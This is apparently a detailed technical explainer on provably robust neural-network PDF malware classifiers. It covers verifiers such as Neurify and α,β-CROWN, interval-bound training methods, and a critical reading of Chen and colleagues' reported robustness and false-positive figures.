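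Splitting inputs works poorly when there are many of them. Cutting each of the 1,190 free features under /Root/Pages once would produce 2¹¹⁹⁰ parts, as many as there are combinations to try. Neurify therefore splits on neurons. It picks a neuron whose sum could be positive or negative, preferring one with a large effect on the output, and considers the rows that turn it off separately from those that turn it on. In the toy example these are the cases s ≤ 1 and s > 1, and both have a bound of 0.2. A condition such as s ≤ 1 involves several features at once, so it can't be written as a separate range for each feature. Neurify passes each case to a linear solver, a standard program for optimising linear formulas under linear conditions.

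The solver may also return a row that appears to violate the property. Neurify then runs the real network on that row to check whether the violation is genuine. If it isn't, Neurify splits on another neuron.

On the aircraft networks, Neurify was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal, though results for individual properties ranged from slightly slower to 45 times faster. Splitting on neurons mattered more on a larger digit-recognition network with 4,804 neurons. When each pixel could change by up to 5 brightness levels, the relaxation alone left 58 of 100 images undecided, and splitting reduced this to 12.

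Wang and colleagues also tested Neurify on Android malware classifiers with 545,334 inputs. They checked a property much like insertion, that adding permissions to a malicious app must not make it look benign. The largest classifier had two layers of 200 neurons, the same as the PDF classifier. With a limit of one hour per case, Neurify proved 297 of 500 cases safe, found violations in 27 and ran out of time on 176. For a classifier with two layers of 50 neurons, it left 21 undecided.

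The paper's more detailed breakdown of these results swaps the counts for safe and violated cases. The counts given here are more plausible if the breakdown runs from small permitted changes to large ones, as seems likely. In that order, the swapped counts would mean that the number of safe cases rises as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes.

Checking the 143,472 test intervals for property B would take more than 16 years on one machine at an hour each. Most would finish far sooner, but the possible running time helps explain why a single quick bound was attractive in 2020. Chen and colleagues describe the relaxation but do not mention splitting, so a longer calculation might have proved that some of the files they counted as unproven were safe.

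### What newer verifiers could settle

Later verifiers kept the linear formulas and improved the search around them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these, α,β-CROWN, came first in that year's annual competition for neural network verifiers.

The α in α,β-CROWN refers to choosing a better lower line for each neuron. When a neuron may be on or off, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so every such slope gives a sound bound. For the margin 0.4 − 0.2s + ReLU(s − 1), a slope of 0.2 replaces the ReLU with 0.2(s − 1). The terms in s cancel, and the bound is exactly 0.2 without any splitting. For the other margin in the table, the best slope is 0.5, which Neurify's formula happens to produce. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes in every layer at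 once by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that raises the bound.

The β part reduces the computation needed for splitting by avoiding the linear solver. Consider the case s ≤ 1, where the ReLU is off and the margin is 0.4 − 0.2s. Ignoring the condition and letting s reach 2 gives a bound of 0. Under the condition, s − 1 is never positive, so adding 0.2(s − 1) never raises the margin formula's value. The sum is 0.2 for every s, so 0.2 is a sound bound. The program searches for the multiplier, here 0.2, in the same way as it searches for the slopes. The method needs only multiplications and additions, which a graphics processor (GPU) can carry out for many cases at once. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), one GPU can process tens of thousands of parts of a range simultaneously.

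In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, used the same bounds with adjustable slopes but no splitting, and produced 544 proofs. The programs differ in other ways, so the gap in proofs is only a rough measure of what the additional search contributes.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In the previous year's contest, reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million weights. It solved only 62.5% of those for vision transformers with about 70,000 weights, whose operations are harder to enclose between lines. However, the α,β-CROWN team had proposed the transformer problems and removed the easy ones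 beforehand.

By these standards the PDF classifier looks manageable, with 400 ReLU neurons in two plain layers. The 2026 competition included malware classifiers of similar size, with about 4,000 inputs and between 102,000 and 1.5 million weights, and allowed about 100 seconds per problem. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also use mixed integer programming, an exact method that represents each uncertain neuron by a variable that must be 0 or 1. For the PDF classifier, α,β-CROWN could probably settle many of the cases that a single relaxed bound leaves open, either by proving them or by finding a row that the network labels benign.

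It is hard to predict how many cases a verifier would finish for the PDF properties, because they allow unusually large changes. Many of the image problems in the neural network verification competition let each pixel change by only 1/255 or 2/255 of its range, while an insertion under /Root/Pages lets 1,190 features of the example file vary across their whole range. Networks trained to be provably robust can also be hard to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per case, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 cases across six image classifiers trained that way, including 14% of the cases for the hardest classifier.

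A sound method can still have an unsound implementation. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition returned at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN returned one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, returned 94. Rounding is a known source of error, and Neurify guards against it by rounding its bounds outwards. Ladner and colleagues eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

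### Half a path

Because the ranges include fractions, even an exact verifier can fail to prove a safe file. Suppose an insertion can change one feature, x, and the margin is

```
margin = 0.4 − x + 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)
```

The margin is 0.4 with or without the path, so the file is safe in both cases. At x = 0.5, the margin drops to −0.1. A complete verifier working on the full range would correctly report a violation there, but no file can contain half a path.

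The bound on the first layer doesn't have this problem, because it reaches its minimum and maximum at inputs made up of zeros and ones. The problem arises when a ReLU changes the slope of the margin at a feature value between 0 and 1. Splitting on the feature itself removes the problem, because the two parts are then x = 0 and x = 1, but doing this for every combination of 1,190 features is infeasible.

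Mixed integer programming can require the features to be 0 or 1, although each added requirement may lengthen the search. Another approach builds the requirement into the network. One set of competition problems uses networks with a second output that becomes positive whenever an input is fractional, and a counterexample counts only if that output is zero or less. Those networks have at most 100 inputs.

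A verifier could exclude impossible trees in a similar way, by requiring that a child's value never exceed its parent's when both are on the feature list. The competition's problem format could not express such linear conditions until the 2026 version. For deletion within /Root/OpenAction in the example file, requiring whole-number values and enforcing this parent-child condition would reduce the range to the eleven rows that describe a possible tree. A counterexample among them would correspond to a PDF that someone could build, though its exploit might no longer run.

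## Training the classifier

Ordinary training gives a network no reason to satisfy a robustness property. Verifiably robust training calculates the lower bound L on the margin while the network is still learning, and adjusts the weights to raise it. Chen and colleagues went through seven steps:

1. They divided the Contagio collection into 13,192 training files (6,896 malicious and 6,296 benign) and 6,146 test files (3,448 malicious and 2,698 benign). The malware included web exploits and attachments from targeted email attacks. They describe the split as 70% to 30%, which fits the benign files, but the malicious ones divide two to one.
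2. They extracted the 3,514 path features with Hidost.
3. They parsed the malicious files to find out which subtrees each one had.
4. They turned every permitted choice of subtrees into an interval, as described earlier.
5. They built the small network described in the previous section, with two hidden layers of 200 ReLU neurons.
6. They trained it for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, in mini-batches of 50. Some batches contained ordinary files and others contained intervals. The weights were updated by Adam, a standard algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.01.
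7. They bounded the margin on the test intervals to obtain the VRA.

They trained seven robust networks this way and named each after its properties, from Robust A to Robust A+B+E. All their neural networks, including the ordinary one, had the same architecture and settings. This makes them easier to compare, but any one of them might perform better with different settings.

### From a bound to a loss

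Training minimizes a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Chen and colleagues give cross-entropy as the usual choice. With two classes, the cross-entropy of a malicious file depends only on its margin m:

```
loss(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))
```

The loss is close to zero when the margin is large and positive, 0.69 when the margin is zero, and above 0.69 when it is negative.

Robust training uses the loss of the worst variant an attacker could make, not the loss of the file itself. If D(x) is the set of variants that the property allows for file x, the objective is

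```
minimize over the weights:  sum over files x of  [ max over x′ in D(x) of loss(x′) ]
```

Training the classifier is a min-max problem. The inner part looks for the attacker's best edit with the weights fixed, and the outer part looks for the weights that make that edit least harmful.

Equation 2 in Chen and colleagues' paper has a sum over the variants where it should have a maximum. The surrounding text describes a maximum, and the next equation, which gives the loss they used in training, has one. The difference matters because an attacker needs only one variant that works. Suppose 31 of the 32 combinations for deletion within the example file's /Root/OpenAction each have a loss of 0.01, and the network labels the last one benign, with a loss of 2. The average loss is only 0.07, so a network trained on the sum could look nearly perfect even though an attacker could still disguise the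 file easily.

Finding the exact maximum is too slow to do at every training step, but the bound L provides a substitute. Cross-entropy falls as the margin rises, so the worst variant is the one with the lowest margin, and that margin is never below L. Therefore

```
true worst-case loss ≤ log(1 + e^(−L))
```

The right-hand side is the robust loss. In the first toy network of the previous section, symbolic intervals gave the true minimum, L = 1, for a robust loss of 0.31. Plain intervals gave L = −1, for a robust loss of 1.31. A robust loss below 0.69 means L is above zero, which proves the property for that interval.

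*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes the same step for any number of classes. The method calculates the cross-entropy of the worst-case scores, which are the lower bound of the correct class's score and the upper bounds of all the others. Bounding the differences between scores without first bounding each score gave a small but consistent improvement.

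A program computes the bound from the network's weights with simple arithmetic, so it can also calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the bound. Training then uses gradient descent, as usual.

The robust loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so minimizing it lowers that bound. If the robust loss falls from 1.3 to 0.3, no permitted edit can produce a loss above 0.3. The true worst-case loss can still rise at some training steps while staying within the bound.

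Adversarial training, the main alternative, has no such ceiling. It runs an attack to estimate the inner maximum, then trains on the variant the attack finds. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that the loss on that variant is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value may only mean that the attack missed a worse variant.

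### Balancing the two losses

Chen and colleagues added the ordinary loss and the robust loss with equal weight:

```
total loss = ordinary loss + robust loss
```

They did so because earlier work had found that training for robustness alone reduces accuracy. This classifier's five properties apply only to malware, so a network trained for them alone could satisfy them all by labeling every file malicious. Only the ordinary loss on benign files penalizes that solution.

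*MixTrain* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which shares three of the PDF paper's four authors, had already studied the balance between ordinary and robust training. After 60 epochs of robust training on a small image classifier, switching to ordinary training lowered the ordinary loss and raised the robust loss. Switching from ordinary to robust training had the opposite effect.

To fix this, they adjusted the weights of the two losses during training. They raised α, the share of the weight given to the robust loss, by 0.05 after each epoch in which accuracy on a sample of the training data was above a target, and lowered it by 0.05 otherwise. On the same kind of image classifier, a fixed α of 0.5 gave a VRA of 30.9%, and the adjustable α gave 37.6% with about the same accuracy.

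The PDF classifier used fixed weights. A version of this rule for malware could set a target FPR instead of a target accuracy, and reduce α whenever the FPR on held-out benign files exceeded the target.

### Training for several properties at once

To train for more than one property, Chen and colleagues mixed the batches at random. For Robust A+B, some batches contained ordinary files, some deletion intervals and others insertion intervals. This kept the network from training on one task for so long that it became much worse at the others.

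The training mixture has to include both insertion and deletion properties because neither implies the other. E implies B, but a bound that is too loose to prove E over its single wide interval may still prove B, so including both in Robust A+B+E is not necessarily redundant.

The proportions in which the batches are mixed also matter. One full pass through the data for Robust A+B would take about 264 batches of ordinary files, 613 of deletion intervals and 5,768 of insertion intervals. Insertion would account for 87% of the updates, even though the formula gives the ordinary and robust losses equal weight. Strict alternation would give each task a third of the updates. Chen and colleagues describe the batches both as randomly mixed and as alternating, so the actual proportions are unclear.

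Training on each interval separately also changes the objective slightly. For property B, a file's worst-case loss is the highest of its 42 interval losses. If the intervals count as separate training examples, as the reported totals suggest, training minimizes the average of these losses. With 41 losses of 0.01 and one of 1.3, the average is only 0.04, but the classifier is still not proven robust on that file. Giving extra weight to each file's worst interval would bring the objective closer to the property.

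### Training time

The number of intervals accounts for most of the differences in training time on the single graphics card that Chen and colleagues used:

| Network | Training intervals | Minutes | Minutes per 1,000 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust A | 30,655 | 11 | 0.36 |
| Robust B | 288,414 | 102 | 0.35 |
| Robust C | 62,445 | 25 | 0.40 |
| Robust D | 288,414 | 104 | 0.36 |
| Robust E | 6,867 | 6 | 0.87 |
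| Robust A+B | 319,069 | 84 | 0.26 |
| Robust A+B+E | 325,936 | 84 | 0.26 |

The ordinary network took less than a minute to train. Robust B had about nine times as many intervals as Robust A and took about nine times as long. Robust E allows the largest insertions but trained fastest because it has only one interval per file. Its time per interval is high, probably because training also spends time on ordinary files, which outnumber its intervals by almost two to one.

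The combined networks don't fit the pattern. Robust A+B has more intervals than Robust B and would have taken about 113 minutes at the same rate, but it took 84. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the random mixing did not include every interval in every epoch.

The other technique in MixTrain is to calculate the robust loss for only a random sample of the training data, which need not do much harm. In a test with 50,000 images, Wang and colleagues found that a sample of 1,000 had nearly the same distribution of robust losses as the whole set. With one sampled image per batch of 50, their small image classifier trained in 15 minutes and reached a VRA of 37.6%. With 20 per batch, it trained in 2 hours 42 minutes and reached a VRA of 45.4%, with almost the same accuracy.

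For property B, drawing one of the 42 intervals at random for each file would reduce the number of intervals per epoch from 288,414 to 6,867, the same as for property E, and training might then take minutes. But the intervals vary widely in size. Over 20 epochs, a given file would have less than a 50% chance of ever being trained on insertion under /Root/Pages, which frees about a third of all features. It would be better to draw the large subtrees more often.

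### Which bound to train with

It seems obvious that a tighter bound should train a better network, since its robust loss is closer to the true worst case. Experiments on images have repeatedly found the opposite. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same digit-recognition network with five bounds, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3 of its range:

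| Bound used in training | Tightness | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Symbolic intervals, as in ReluVal | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, unmixed | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Parallel lines, as in Neurify | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The tightness score reflects how many images each bound could certify on an ordinarily trained network, over a range of permitted changes. Plain intervals had the lowest tightness score but worked best for training. Chen and colleagues call their method symbolic interval analysis, but it corresponds to the Neurify row because it includes the linear relaxation.

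Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to how the bounds respond to small changes in the weights, which can make some bounds jump. In the toy margin h1 − h2, suppose training changes the second neuron from ReLU(x3 + x4) to ReLU(x3 + x4 − 0.001). The neuron was always on, but now it is off when both features are 0. ReluVal's method replaces the neuron's formula with a constant range, so the terms no longer cancel and L drops from 1 to about −1. The network has hardly changed, and the drop could not be predicted from the gradient. CROWN has a similar problem because it switches abruptly between two lower lines for each uncertain neuron.

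Neurify's parallel lines don't jump, and L stays at 1 in the same example. Jovanović and colleagues found that other bounds do badly because they are too sensitive, meaning that the loss bends sharply as the weights change, so a gradient calculated at one point poorly predicts the loss a step away. They also proved that a strictly tighter bound could never do worse with a perfect optimizer, so the paradox comes from the difficulty of optimization rather than from tightness itself.

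Training with plain intervals is called interval bound propagation (IBP). Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) trained large networks with related bounds in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, and Gowal and colleagues later showed that plain intervals could work well when carefully tuned. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On a small digit-recognition network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and two minutes with a method based on linear relaxation.

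IBP works because training adjusts the network to tighten the ranges IBP computes, which are very loose at first. For one digit-recognition network, IBP could not rule out errors on 8.21% of the test images, and an exact method that needs far more computation reduced this only to 8.05%.

This adaptation is specific to the bound used in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained another digit network with IBP, its verified error (the share of images not proven robust) was 10.68% with IBP and 65.26% with CROWN, which is usually the tighter bound. Verification should therefore include the training bound, with other bounds used only to add to its proofs.

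IBP's weakness is instability. Zhang and colleagues report that training with it alone frequently diverges because the early bounds are so loose. Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by starting with no permitted changes and slowly increasing them to full size. They also started with only the ordinary loss and gradually shifted weight to the robust loss, usually ending with equal weights. For PDFs, one could let an absent feature rise only to 0.1 at first, then gradually raise that limit to 1. Chen and colleagues describe no such schedule, although MixTrain had used one.

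CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, uses plain intervals for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation only for the final margin. Training normally starts with this tighter bound to get through the unstable early phase, then gradually moves to plain IBP. The unmixed version in the table above doesn't make this switch. The full method reduced verified error on digits from 8.55% to 7.02%. A method that used linear relaxation throughout took eight times as long and four times as much memory on a small network.

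CROWN-IBP would suit the PDF classifier because the computation in its final step grows with the number of outputs, and the classifier has only two classes. The bounds from different methods would also differ less than in a deep image network, because every method bounds the first layer's sums exactly and the methods differ only from the second layer on. Chen and colleagues trained only with symbolic intervals, and it is unknown whether IBP would have done better on their data.

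### What newer work recommends

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bound propagation (IBP) as being at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training. Two of these, SABR and MTL-IBP, combine it with adversarial training. SABR uses an attack to find a damaging variant and bounds the loss only in a small region around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack's loss and the IBP loss. In both methods, the training loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so robustness has to be proved by verification after training.

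Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP after tuning each with 300 training runs per benchmark. They looked for the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy rather than a single best setting. When the permitted changes were small, SABR usually did best if ordinary accuracy was the priority, and MTL-IBP gave the strongest guarantees. When the changes were larger, all four methods performed similarly. Shifting gradually from the ordinary to the robust loss, which some later work had stopped doing, was important for the two older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP.

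Kaulen and colleagues tested only image classifiers and warn that their findings may not carry over to other data or other kinds of change. They found that newer methods offered little advantage when changes were large, and PDF properties are closer to that case because they let features vary over their whole range. IBP or CROWN-IBP with a gradual schedule therefore seems a sensible starting point.

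Their approach to tuning is easier to apply to a PDF classifier. The trade-off would be between VRA and FPR, and users could choose a network according to how many false alarms they could tolerate. At 84 minutes per run, 300 runs would take about 17 days on the 2020 hardware, or just over a day if sampling reduced each run to six minutes.

Tuning also needs a separate validation set. Kaulen and colleagues found that choosing settings on the test set, a common practice in the field, always gave better-looking results than choosing them on separate validation files. The 2020 split has no validation set. Setting aside a tenth of its benign training files would provide about 630, so a single false alarm would mean an FPR of 0.16%. A larger collection would therefore be better.

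### Signs of trouble

A rising FPR is the first thing to watch for. If it rises while the robust loss keeps falling, the network is moving towards labeling every file malicious. Overall accuracy can hide this because malicious files make up more than half of the data. Reducing the weight of the robust loss may help, but if the property's ranges contain the rows of real benign files, only narrowing the property will help.

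Training the network for one robustness property can also weaken another. Training for insertion alone roughly halved the share of malware that Chen and colleagues could prove robust to deletion. A single combined loss may not show this, especially when most batches train one property, so it is better to track the robust loss for each property separately.

Loose bounds are harder to recognize, because a high robust loss can mean either that the network is easy to evade or that the bound is poor. Running an attack within the same limits helps to tell which. If the attack finds a variant with a high loss, the weakness is real. If it finds only low losses while the robust loss stays high, the bound is probably too loose, though the attack may have missed a variant with a high loss.

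When the bound is very loose, much of the gradient goes into narrowing the ranges, for example by shrinking the weights, instead of correcting mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this in a network trained with linear relaxation. As the permitted changes increased, its weights stopped growing and then shrank slightly, while its verified error rose. They suspected that the training was restricting the network too much. Increasing the permitted changes more slowly, or using a different bound in the early epochs, may prevent this.

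## What was proved, and what it cost in false positives

Chen and colleagues calculated VRAs for their seven robust networks and twelve other classifiers on all five properties, including those a robust network had not been trained for. Each VRA is a share of the 3,416 malicious test files that they could parse. The caption of their results table gives 3,461 files, but two digits were probably swapped by mistake. One of the scores, 91.86%, is 3,138 files out of 3,416, and no whole number of files out of 3,461 rounds to it.

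### The rival classifiers

One of the twelve was the ordinary network, which had the same architecture but no robust training. Five others used adversarial retraining, which adds altered malware to the training data. For Adv Retrain A+B, the altered files had either lost one entire subtree or gained one full subtree. The network learned from extreme cases of the edits that properties A and B allow, but its training did not bound its output for the edits in between.

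Two of the classifiers were ensembles. One of them, Ensemble A+B, makes copies of a file, each with a different subtree removed, and runs a neural network on every copy. If the network labels any copy malicious, the ensemble labels the file malicious. When an attacker has inserted benign-looking material in one subtree, one of the copies lacks all of that material, so the network should still detect the malware.

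The last four were monotonic classifiers of the kind Incer and colleagues had proposed, in which adding a feature can never lower the malicious score. Each classifier consists of 10 to 2,000 small decision trees, trained in sequence so that each tree corrects the errors of those before it. The three larger versions had similar scores, and the table includes the one with 100 trees.

All figures are percentages. The last five columns give the VRA, first for the two deletion properties and then for the three insertion properties:

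| Classifier | Accuracy | FPR | A: delete in 1 | C: delete in 2 | B: insert in 1 | D: insert in 41 | E: insert in 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.95 | 0.07 | 90.25 | 49.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adv Retrain A+B | 99.92 | 0.15 | 98.51 | 87.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble A+B | 99.87 | 0.26 | 97.22 | 7.43 | 99.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Monotonic 100 | 99.04 | 1.78 | 7.67 | 0 | 99.04 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
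| Robust A | 99.84 | 0.33 | 99.77 | 89.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust B | 99.72 | 0.59 | 46.43 | 1.26 | 99.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust D | 98.96 | 2.30 | 18.00 | 9.84 | 92.21 | 99.91 | 99.91 |
| Robust E | 99.14 | 1.93 | 62.68 | 6.12 | 91.86 | 99.21 | 99.21 |
| Robust A+B | 99.74 | 0.56 | 99.68 | 85.28 | 91.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust A+B+E | 99.15 | 1.89 | 99.03 | 58.58 | 99.00 | 88.96 | 88.99 |

Some of the competing classifiers' scores come from reasoning about their design, not from a calculated bound. A monotonic classifier is robust to insertion for every malicious file it detects, so its VRA on B, D and E should equal its detection rate. Chen and colleagues instead entered its overall accuracy, 99.04%, which also counts mistakes on benign files. The accuracy and FPR imply 59 errors, made up of 48 false alarms and 11 missed malicious files, so its insertion scores should be about 99.7%.

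The ensemble's 99.97% on B is its ordinary detection rate, on the reasoning that an insertion in one subtree cannot change its label. This reasoning seems to have a gap. If an attacker inserts pages under /Root/Pages in the example file, the only copy without the insertion is the one with all of /Root/Pages removed, and the guarantee holds only if the network labels that copy malicious. The ensemble labels a file malicious if any copy is labeled malicious, so its ordinary detection could depend on a different copy. The true figure may still be close to 99.97%, because the network's training data included files with a subtree removed. But the other ensemble, which judges each subtree separately and was meant to satisfy property D by a similar argument, had a VRA of zero on every property when Chen and colleagues calculated bounds for it.

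### Insertion against deletion

The ordinary network is already fairly robust to deletion, with 90.25% on property A, but has no robustness to insertion. This is probably because malicious files in collections like this one stand out partly because they lack parts such as metadata. Inserting the missing parts makes a file look more like a complete document, while deleting more of it doesn't.

Training for insertion reverses this. Robust B has a VRA of 99.77% on property B but only 46.43% on property A, about half the ordinary network's score on A. To satisfy B, a network has to rely on evidence that inserted material cannot outweigh, such as the paths leading to a script, but an attacker can delete those paths. Loose bounds explain little of the drop, because an attack limited to property A got past Robust B with about half of the files.

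The conflict is sharpest for the monotonic classifier, which scores 7.67% on property A and zero on property C. If a monotonic classifier labels the example file malicious after /Root/OpenAction is deleted, it must also label as malicious every document that contains the six remaining paths. Those paths belong to a plain page, and most ordinary PDFs contain them. The classifier can keep its FPR low only by labelling the stripped file benign, and then it fails property A.

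The monotonic classifier's deletion scores are exact for these features, although Chen and colleagues call them lower bounds. They tested the deletion of whole subtrees, which leaves the fewest features and therefore the lowest malicious score. Property A allows that deletion, so a file that fails the test violates the property.

Neural networks without the monotonic constraint can learn robustness to both deletion and insertion. Robust A+B has a VRA of 99.68% on property A and 91.86% on property B. Property E applies only to malware, so a network trained for it can still label the six plain paths malicious on their own but benign alongside a normal document's other paths. In the comparison, only Robust A+B+E, Robust D and Robust E have a VRA above zero on all five properties, and Robust D and Robust E have much lower deletion scores than Robust A+B+E.

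### The headline figure

The abstract of the paper gives an average VRA of 92.27% over three properties, with an accuracy of 99.74% and an FPR of 0.56%. This is Robust A+B's average on A, B and C:

```
(99.68 + 91.86 + 85.28) / 3 = 92.27
```

The average leaves out D and E, on which Robust A+B has a VRA of zero. Including them would lower the average to 55.36%. For Robust A+B+E, the average is 85.54% over the same three properties and 86.91% over all five.

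Between 77.14% and 85.28% of the files are proven safe from all three kinds of edit, not 92.27%. A file proven safe under C is also safe under A, so the files proven safe under all three are those in both the 91.86% proven for B and the 85.28% proven for C.

Chen and colleagues' conclusion also mislabels 99.68% and 85.28% as the scores for insertion and deletion. Both are deletion scores, the first for deleting one subtree and the second for deleting two. The insertion score is 91.86%.

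### Scores that should not be possible

Property E implies B and property C implies A, so a network should score at least as high on B as on E, and at least as high on A as on C. The deletion scores are all consistent with this, but some of the insertion scores are not.

The calculation proved property E for 3,413 files with Robust D, but property B for only 3,150. So for at least 263 files, it proved that insertion anywhere is harmless but failed to prove it for insertion in a single subtree. The same is true of at least 251 files with Robust E.

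Loose bounds could cause this, because the linear relaxation can become worse when the range becomes narrower. As an example, let a and b be absent features in two different subtrees, with

```
s = 1.5a + 0.5b
margin = 0.55 − 0.5s + ReLU(s − 1)
```

If an attacker can insert both, s runs from 0 to 2 and the lower line for the ReLU has a slope of 1/2. The terms in s cancel, leaving a bound of 0.05, which proves the file safe. If the attacker can insert only a, s runs from 0 to 1.5 and the slope becomes 1/3. The bound drops to about −0.03, so the proof fails even though the attacker has fewer choices.

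If this is the cause, fixing it takes no further calculation, because a proof for E is also a proof for B. Robust D's VRA on B is therefore at least 99.91%, and Robust E's is at least 99.21%.

Looseness could also explain a smaller anomaly in Robust A+B+E, which has proofs for 3,040 files on E and 3,039 on D. For most files, one of D's 42 intervals is identical to E's single interval, and the other 41 are no wider. A file that passes on the shared interval but fails on another would count towards E but not D.

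A reporting error is another possibility. Robust A+B and Robust E have exactly the same score on B, 91.86%, or 3,138 files. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied the number into the wrong row. If Robust A+B's figure is the wrong one, the 92.27% average is wrong too. The attack results show that Robust A+B's true robustness on B is at most 99.97%, so its average could be at most 94.98%. The code and trained models are public, so rerunning the verification could settle the question.

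### Proved and attacked scores

Chen and colleagues also attacked the networks within the limits of each property to see how far the VRAs might fall below the networks' true robustness. Their attack changes rows of features, not actual PDFs. It uses the network's gradient to choose which permitted feature to change next, and stops when the network labels the row benign or no permitted change is left.

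In the table, the first number in each pair is the VRA and the second is the ERA. The true robustness lies between them:

| Classifier | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.25 to 98.51 | 0 to 0 | 49.82 to 88.44 | 0 to 0 |
| Adv Retrain A+B | 98.51 to 99.80 | 0 to 84.60 | 87.47 to 91.42 | 0 to 94.70 |
| Robust B | 46.43 to 50.06 | 99.77 to 99.97 | 1.26 to 27.61 | 0 to 0 |
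| Robust A+B | 99.68 to 99.77 | 91.86 to 99.97 | 85.28 to 91.04 | 0 to 0 |
| Robust A+B+E | 99.03 to 99.56 | 99.00 to 99.91 | 58.58 to 90.66 | 88.99 to 99.21 |

On property B, the attack got only one of the 3,416 files past Robust A+B. For another 277 files, about 8%, there is neither a proof nor a successful attack. One of the newer verifiers would be most useful on these files.

Some of the zeros are real failures, since insertion in a single subtree got every file past the ordinary network and insertion anywhere got every file past Robust A+B. A network can therefore be almost perfectly robust to insertion in one subtree but have no robustness when the attacker can use all of them.

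Adv Retrain A+B is much harder to judge. It has no proofs of robustness under B, yet the attack failed on 84.6% of the files. Either the network is fairly robust and the bounds are too loose to show it, or a better attack would succeed more often. The attack was weak, because it failed on 94.7% of files under E, where it could insert anywhere, even though any insertion that works under B is also allowed under E. The true figure for E therefore can't be higher than 84.6%, as Chen and colleagues also point out.

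### False positives in files and alarms

Robust training reduced accuracy almost entirely by raising more false alarms. On the 2,698 benign test files, the ordinary network raised 2 false alarms, Robust A+B raised 15 and Robust A+B+E raised 51. Each of the three networks missed one of the 3,448 unaltered malicious test files.

Fifteen false alarms may not sound like many, but malware made up 56% of this test set and is far rarer in ordinary use. Suppose one scanned file in 1,000 is malicious. A million files then include 1,000 malicious ones and 999,000 benign ones. With a detection rate close to 100%, the share of alarms that are real is

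```
1,000 / (1,000 + 999,000 × FPR)
```

| Network | False alarms in the test | False alarms per million files | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2 | 700 | 59% |
| Adv Retrain A+B | 4 | 1,500 | 40% |
| Robust A+B | 15 | 5,600 | 15% |
| Robust A+B+E | 51 | 18,900 | 5% |

In the paper's test, 99.57% of Robust A+B's alarms were real. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, fewer than one in six alarms would be real. If one file in 100 were malicious, as might happen after a filter removed the obviously harmless files, about 64% would be real.

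The test is too small to measure such low rates precisely. A 95% confidence interval for the ordinary network's FPR runs from about 0.01% to 0.27%, so between 27% and 92% of its alarms could be real. For Robust A+B the interval runs from about 0.3% to 0.9%, so between 10% and 24% could be real. Robust training probably did raise the FPR, but Robust A+B and Robust B differ by only one false positive. These intervals also assume that future benign files resemble Contagio's, which may not be true of the files a particular organisation receives.

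All these rates depend on labelling a file malicious whenever its malicious score is higher than its benign score. One could instead require the margin between the scores to exceed some threshold t. This would reduce false alarms, and every file whose bound L is above t would still have a proof. Trying different values of t would show how much VRA falls as false alarms decrease, without training another network. Chen and colleagues report only the result for t = 0.

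### Why larger distances cost more

In these results, allowing edits in more subtrees came with more false alarms. The number of false alarms rose from 9 to 28 when deletion was allowed in two subtrees instead of one, and from 16 to 62 when insertion was allowed in 41 subtrees instead of one. Chen and colleagues had expected this, since a larger set of variants contains more that resemble benign files.

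For insertion anywhere, some of these false alarms may be unavoidable on this data, because satisfying property E for a malicious file forces a false alarm on every benign file that contains all of the malicious file's paths. This may be why such different classifiers raised nearly the same number of false alarms (48 for the monotonic decision trees, 51 for Robust A+B+E and 52 for Robust E). One could check by counting the benign test files that contain every path of some malicious file. If the count is close to 50, better training will not reduce false alarms much, and only different features or a narrower property will.

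The similar numbers also suggest that making property E weaker than the monotonic property brought little benefit. Property E lets a classifier treat additions as evidence that other files are benign, but this did not lower the FPR on this dataset. Chen and colleagues still preferred their combined networks, partly because robustness to deletion made the networks harder to evade when attackers ignored the limits.

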